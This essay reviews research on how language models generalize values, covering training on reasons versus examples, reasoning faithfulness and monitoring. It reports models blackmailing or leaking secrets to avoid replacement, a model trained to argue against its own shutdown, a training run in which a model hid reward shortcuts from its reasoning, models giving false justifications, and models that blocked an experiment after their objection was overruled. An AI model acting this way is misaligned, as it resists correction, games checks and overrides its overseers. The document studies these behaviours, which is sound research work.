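Language models do not yet extend their preferences very consistently, even along a single familiar dimension. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more desirable than the last. A ladder might, for example, begin with a country that tolerates private prayer and end with one that protects every form of worship. Models then chose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A model with coherent values should choose a statement at least as often as the weaker ones below it. On average, models did this all the way up the ladder in only 59.5 per cent of comparisons, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, did so in 80 per cent. Yet when models compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they chose the stronger one 97 per cent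 of the time.

The test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and the models' preferences mostly rose. But the models failed much more often on some subjects than on others. With reasoning turned on, they passed 89 per cent of the time on life and species, 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. Lazar suspects that models become incoherent on subjects their moral training did not cover, but he has not yet tested this. He admits that people are often incoherent too, but adds that courts, institutions and other people constrain them.

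### Whether to trust intuitions about strange cases

Copying people's judgments of strange cases is a good idea only if those judgments are reliable. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When offered a programme that would save 200 for certain or a gamble with the same expected result, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When that option was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Training in ethics seems to do little to prevent such inconsistency. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their answers at least as much as it affected other people's.

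The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that we should rely less on intuition and more on slow, explicit reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. He says our gut reactions come from evolution, culture and personal experience, so they are very unlikely to work well on problems that none of these has prepared us for. Critics answer that the premises of explicit reasoning, such as that suffering is bad, are intuitions too. But an intuition that has survived centuries of argument about ordinary cases has more support than a first reaction to an unfamiliar case, such as a teddy bear with brain cells.

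### Asking, abstaining and writing principles

A program could ask people what to do. Asking them would not make their intuitions more reliable, but they could hear the case described in several ways, find out more and argue about it before they answered. A quick online survey would allow little of this, and some of the answers might not come from people. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues cite estimates that between 30 and 90 per cent of responses on such platforms may be fraudulent or otherwise compromised, and AI now writes many of them.

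The program has to recognise that a case is new to ask at the right moment. It could keep every rule that fits the past cases and refer a case to people whenever those rules give different answers. In the example of enjoyment and goals, it would judge the everyday acts itself and refer the drug. But brain tissue can lead the rules to different answers only if at least one of them includes it as a factor. If none does, every rule will class the teddies as profitable toys, and the program will go ahead without asking.

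Asking or abstaining every time may also be impractical. Armstrong imagines that the cheapest company an AI could set up would employ someone who then spends his salary on making the teddies himself. The AI could avoid hiring him, but it would have to decide whether that was worth the extra money. Any large plan has many side effects like this, and an AI that stopped for each one would get little done. A court usually cannot refuse to decide a case, though it can decide narrowly, as Justice Kirby did when he left the question of learners on boats undecided.

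Explicit principles would let people see in advance how an AI would treat the teddies, and object. They would also keep the AI from changing its answer when someone describes the case differently. But a principle that protects "persons" has the same open texture as a ban on vehicles. Lazar argues that no list of rules can cover everything capable agents will encounter, so any written guide will need interpretation.

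Stating the purpose of each principle also helps, and lawmakers sometimes do this. But Hart thought that purposes, too, can fail to settle a case. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted peace and quiet, but they had not considered how much quiet they would give up for children's play until a child arrived with an electric toy car. They, or a judge, then have to make a new decision rather than find one that was already made.

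## Training a model on verdicts compared with training it on reasons

Developers can train a language model on principles and their purposes, along with examples of the conduct they want. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two studies of this approach. In both, models behaved better in unfamiliar situations when their training covered the reasons for good conduct as well as examples of it.

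### The same choices, two different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two descriptions of how an AI should behave. Both included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, on documents discussing the first description, and another copy on documents discussing the second. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences without explaining them.

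The researchers next tested the copies on subjects the conversations had not covered. The copy given the documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other copy favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The learner-driver cases fitted two rules on paper, and this experiment demonstrates the same underdetermination in real models. Both copies trained on the same cheese conversations, so the conversations cannot have determined which value each copy learned. The difference must have come from the documents, which were the only part of the training that differed.

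Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why more conversations would not have helped:

P(rule|choices) ∝ P(choices|rule) × P(rule)

Suppose that after reading the documents about affordability, a learner assigns a probability of 18 per cent to valuing affordability, 2 per cent to valuing American things and 80 per cent to having no preferences. It then sees ten choices between two cheeses. Both values predict all ten, but someone without preferences would make the same ten choices only once in 1,024 times. The probabilities become about 90 per cent for affordability, 10 per cent for American things and less than 1 per cent for no preferences. The choices have almost ruled out having no preferences, but affordability is still nine times as likely as the American value.

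The example fits another of the study's results, although a network does not literally calculate these probabilities. Copies trained on the documents alone generalized less well than copies also trained on the cheese conversations. The conversations seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents described.

A network trained without reasons may generalize in whatever way is easiest to learn. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded simulated agents for picking the odd one out of several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could use any of the three to identify it. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained on rewards alone mostly picked the object with the unique colour. Other agents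 received the same rewards but also had to predict a sentence explaining each choice, which always mentioned the same feature. In the test, they picked the object that was unique in that feature more than 85 per cent of the time.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested their method on more serious conduct. In their test, a model manages a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

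The researchers wrote a document about how an AI should respond to such situations. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI with limited knowledge should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained the models on texts about this document, then on short conversations that demonstrated the right attitude. Each conversation had only one question and involved no tools, so the training was quite unlike the test.

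Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on the documents alone or the conversations alone left misconduct much higher. When the researchers instead trained the same models only on conversations in which the AI reasoned in writing before it answered, misconduct was 48 and 14 per cent respectively.

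The comparison models had therefore also learned from reasons, but they had not been trained on the separate set of documents about the principles. Models trained on the documents and on conversations without written reasoning did better than models trained only on conversations with written reasoning, so the documents made up for the missing reasoning.

This advantage may disappear with enough data. The researchers increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, training on reasoned conversations alone eventually caught up, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. But a model also trained on the documents needed only about a tenth as many reasoned conversations to do equally well. At the largest scale, the test was too easy to distinguish the two methods, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting.

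Training on the documents also made the improvement last better. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gave two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models further training on ordinary questions unrelated to ethics. At its worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, compared with 39 per cent for the model also trained on the documents. This was a single run, but it suggests that even a model taught with reasons can lose some of what it learned when its developers train it for something else.

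### Bare rules and explained rules

AI companies disagree about how much to explain to their models. OpenAI's guide for its models mostly gives instructions, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude also tries to give reasons for its instructions. *How political blinders hinder thought* quotes an OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, who was not sure that giving reasons made much difference.

Li and colleagues compared training models on three documents that shared the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third added more detailed subrules instead. The last two documents were the same length, and the models received equal amounts of training on each document. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misconduct.

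They differed more in their effect on a particular failure. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this happened:

| Document | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

A reason can rule out a misreading that a rule's wording allows, as the purpose of a tyre regulation did in the case of the farmer's poultry shed. But subrules helped too, so Barak's doubt is partly justified. Subrules may work well when their writers can foresee the situations a model will face. They would be less useful for a case like Armstrong's teddies, which is new in ways nobody had thought to write a rule about.

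### Good conduct with and without good reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 for similar misconduct by giving it opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one scenario, the model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to delete it and is having an affair. Across the tests, the model misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs.

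The researchers had Claude generate thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved properly. Training on these responses reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent, although every example showed the model resisting a similar temptation.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the scenarios and the responses. The new responses still showed correct conduct but discussed the ethics of the situation more. The best set of instructions reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Cutting all the datasets to 8,000 examples gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

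In the most efficient training data, the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI, and Claude gave advice. In one conversation, a security expert for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why people who know the grid better should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

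Data size is measured here in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22 |
| Correct conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15 |
| Correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

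The advice data thus worked as well as a set 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests. Almost all the benefit came from having Claude rewrite its first answers to follow the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, misconduct was 19 per cent. When they instead left out Claude's revision of the users' questions, it was 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

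The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of the researchers' automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the original tests had reduced misconduct on those tests without a similar improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A model could do very well on familiar cases without having learned the whole rule, as Bench-Capon's networks did on ordinary welfare claims.

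### What the reasons contributed

These results do not isolate the effect of reasons. The responses in the first dataset also contained some reasoning. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a competitor because this would compromise its integrity. The second dataset contained more and better ethical reasoning, but the extra instructions may also have improved other things, such as how the AI raised its concerns. Rewriting the advice could have made it more sensible as well as better argued.

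More varied training can also reduce a model's misconduct, even when it gives the model no new reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues did this by adding descriptions of tools the model never needed to its training conversations. They had also varied the background instructions.

De la Fuente and Conmy ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems in which the final answer was in a box, and then asked it questions about other subjects. They wanted it to box those answers too. Some versions of the training data had an extra sentence at the start of each response:

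| Training data | Other answers in a box, per cent |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3 |
| Examples with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5 |
| Examples with "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5 |

The sentence about boxes worked best, but an unrelated sentence produced more than half as much improvement, which De la Fuente and Conmy could not explain. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, with rates as low as 21.5 per cent. A comparison of training with and without reasons therefore needs to test the effect of adding irrelevant text of the same kind.

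The sentence about boxes also states a policy without giving a reason for it. It specifies how widely to use boxes, which the mathematics examples left open. When the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the training signal, the model still boxed 97.4 per cent of its other answers. It had learned to state the policy and then follow what it had just written.

De la Fuente and Conmy used fuller reasons in two further experiments. One taught a model concern for animals, and the other taught it to argue against being shut down, for example because its users would lose the knowledge it had built up. In both, responses that gave explicit reasons for the trait strengthened it more than responses that gave ordinary practical reasons for the same recommendations. The method worked for an unwanted trait as well as a desirable one, and the cheese experiment worked with either value, so even bad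 reasons can affect how a model generalizes.

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute about prediction. The models learned the reasons largely by predicting text, the kind of training that critics say can yield only associations. Prediction can therefore teach a model which considerations lie behind a set of verdicts, if the text includes them. But the verdicts alone did not supply these considerations. People wrote the principles from which Claude generated most of the training text, and people would have to decide whether those principles were right.

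### Whether stated reasons cause the answers

A model trained on reasons can give reasons for its conduct, but those reasons may not be what produced it. A judge's opinion can likewise omit sympathy for the defendant that influenced the ruling. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite Claude's constitution without following it. They found that models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that the training did more than teach them to recite. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" somewhat differently, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

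Researchers can test whether a stated reason matters by changing it. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and passes a but-for test, meaning that inserting different reasoning changes the model's subsequent reasoning or its answer.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) used this kind of test on models that wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Editing the steps affected the answers, but not reliably, so something else was also determining them. Edits that made correct steps wrong were more likely to change the answer accordingly than edits that corrected mistakes.

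Another method is to plant a hint and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often gave false justifications for those answers.

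Written reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but it can still help cause the model's answer. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the steps a model writes, which then influence its answer, even if the model never mentions the hint. For some models, other measures classed as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test.

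Unfaithful reasoning also seems to be much rarer on some kinds of question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models produced a made-up justification for an answer they had already reached. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The hint test found a much higher rate of unfaithful reasoning in the same Claude model, partly because it counted only answers that a hint had changed.

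Training can make a model's stated reasons less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the training signal applied directly to the model's written reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

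Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. If those signs are a fair measure, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the model mentioned shortcuts less often in the first run because its reasoning affected the training signal.

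Although the run was small and not part of any model that Google released, it shows the danger of judging a model by its reasons and then training it to give better ones. The training removed much of the evidence of shortcuts from the model's reasoning, but the model still took them. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for detecting misconduct.

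Researchers have also tried to train models to admit what influenced their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to admit when it had been influenced by a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They then rewarded the model for following misleading hints. Afterwards, it acknowledged the influence of hints 94 per cent of the time. It exploited a hint without admitting it in 6 per cent of its responses, compared with 88 per cent for a model that had not had the first stage of training.

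A model can also learn to describe its own behaviour more accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain its answers to one set of questions, and separately taught it how to answer a set of nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. Its explanations were still accurate for 90.5 per cent of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8 per cent of new ones. The explanations had changed along with the model's behaviour, so it was not merely repeating what it had learned to say about the first set.

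*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes two ways to make a model's stated rules agree with its conduct. Developers can train the model to state rules that better predict what it does, or train it to follow the rules it states. Both methods improved consistency in decisions about which requests to refuse. But a model that states a bad rule and follows it is also consistent, so someone still has to judge whether the rule is good.

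A monitor can be worse at judging a model's conduct when it also reads the model's reasoning. Exame reports a simulated security test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions for violations. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or give the number of records. Plausible reasoning may have led the monitor to accept actions it should have questioned. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

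A model may also act on the reason it gives and still act wrongly. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in charge of experiments at a fictional AI laboratory. The model had objected that the next experiment would remove another system's ability to withdraw its consent, and the project leader had overruled it. Five Claude models that Anthropic had trained with methods from *Teaching Claude Why* blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs, though they always told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so this rate does not predict ordinary behaviour. Concern for the other system may well have caused the models to intervene, but it did not give them the authority to overrule the project leader.
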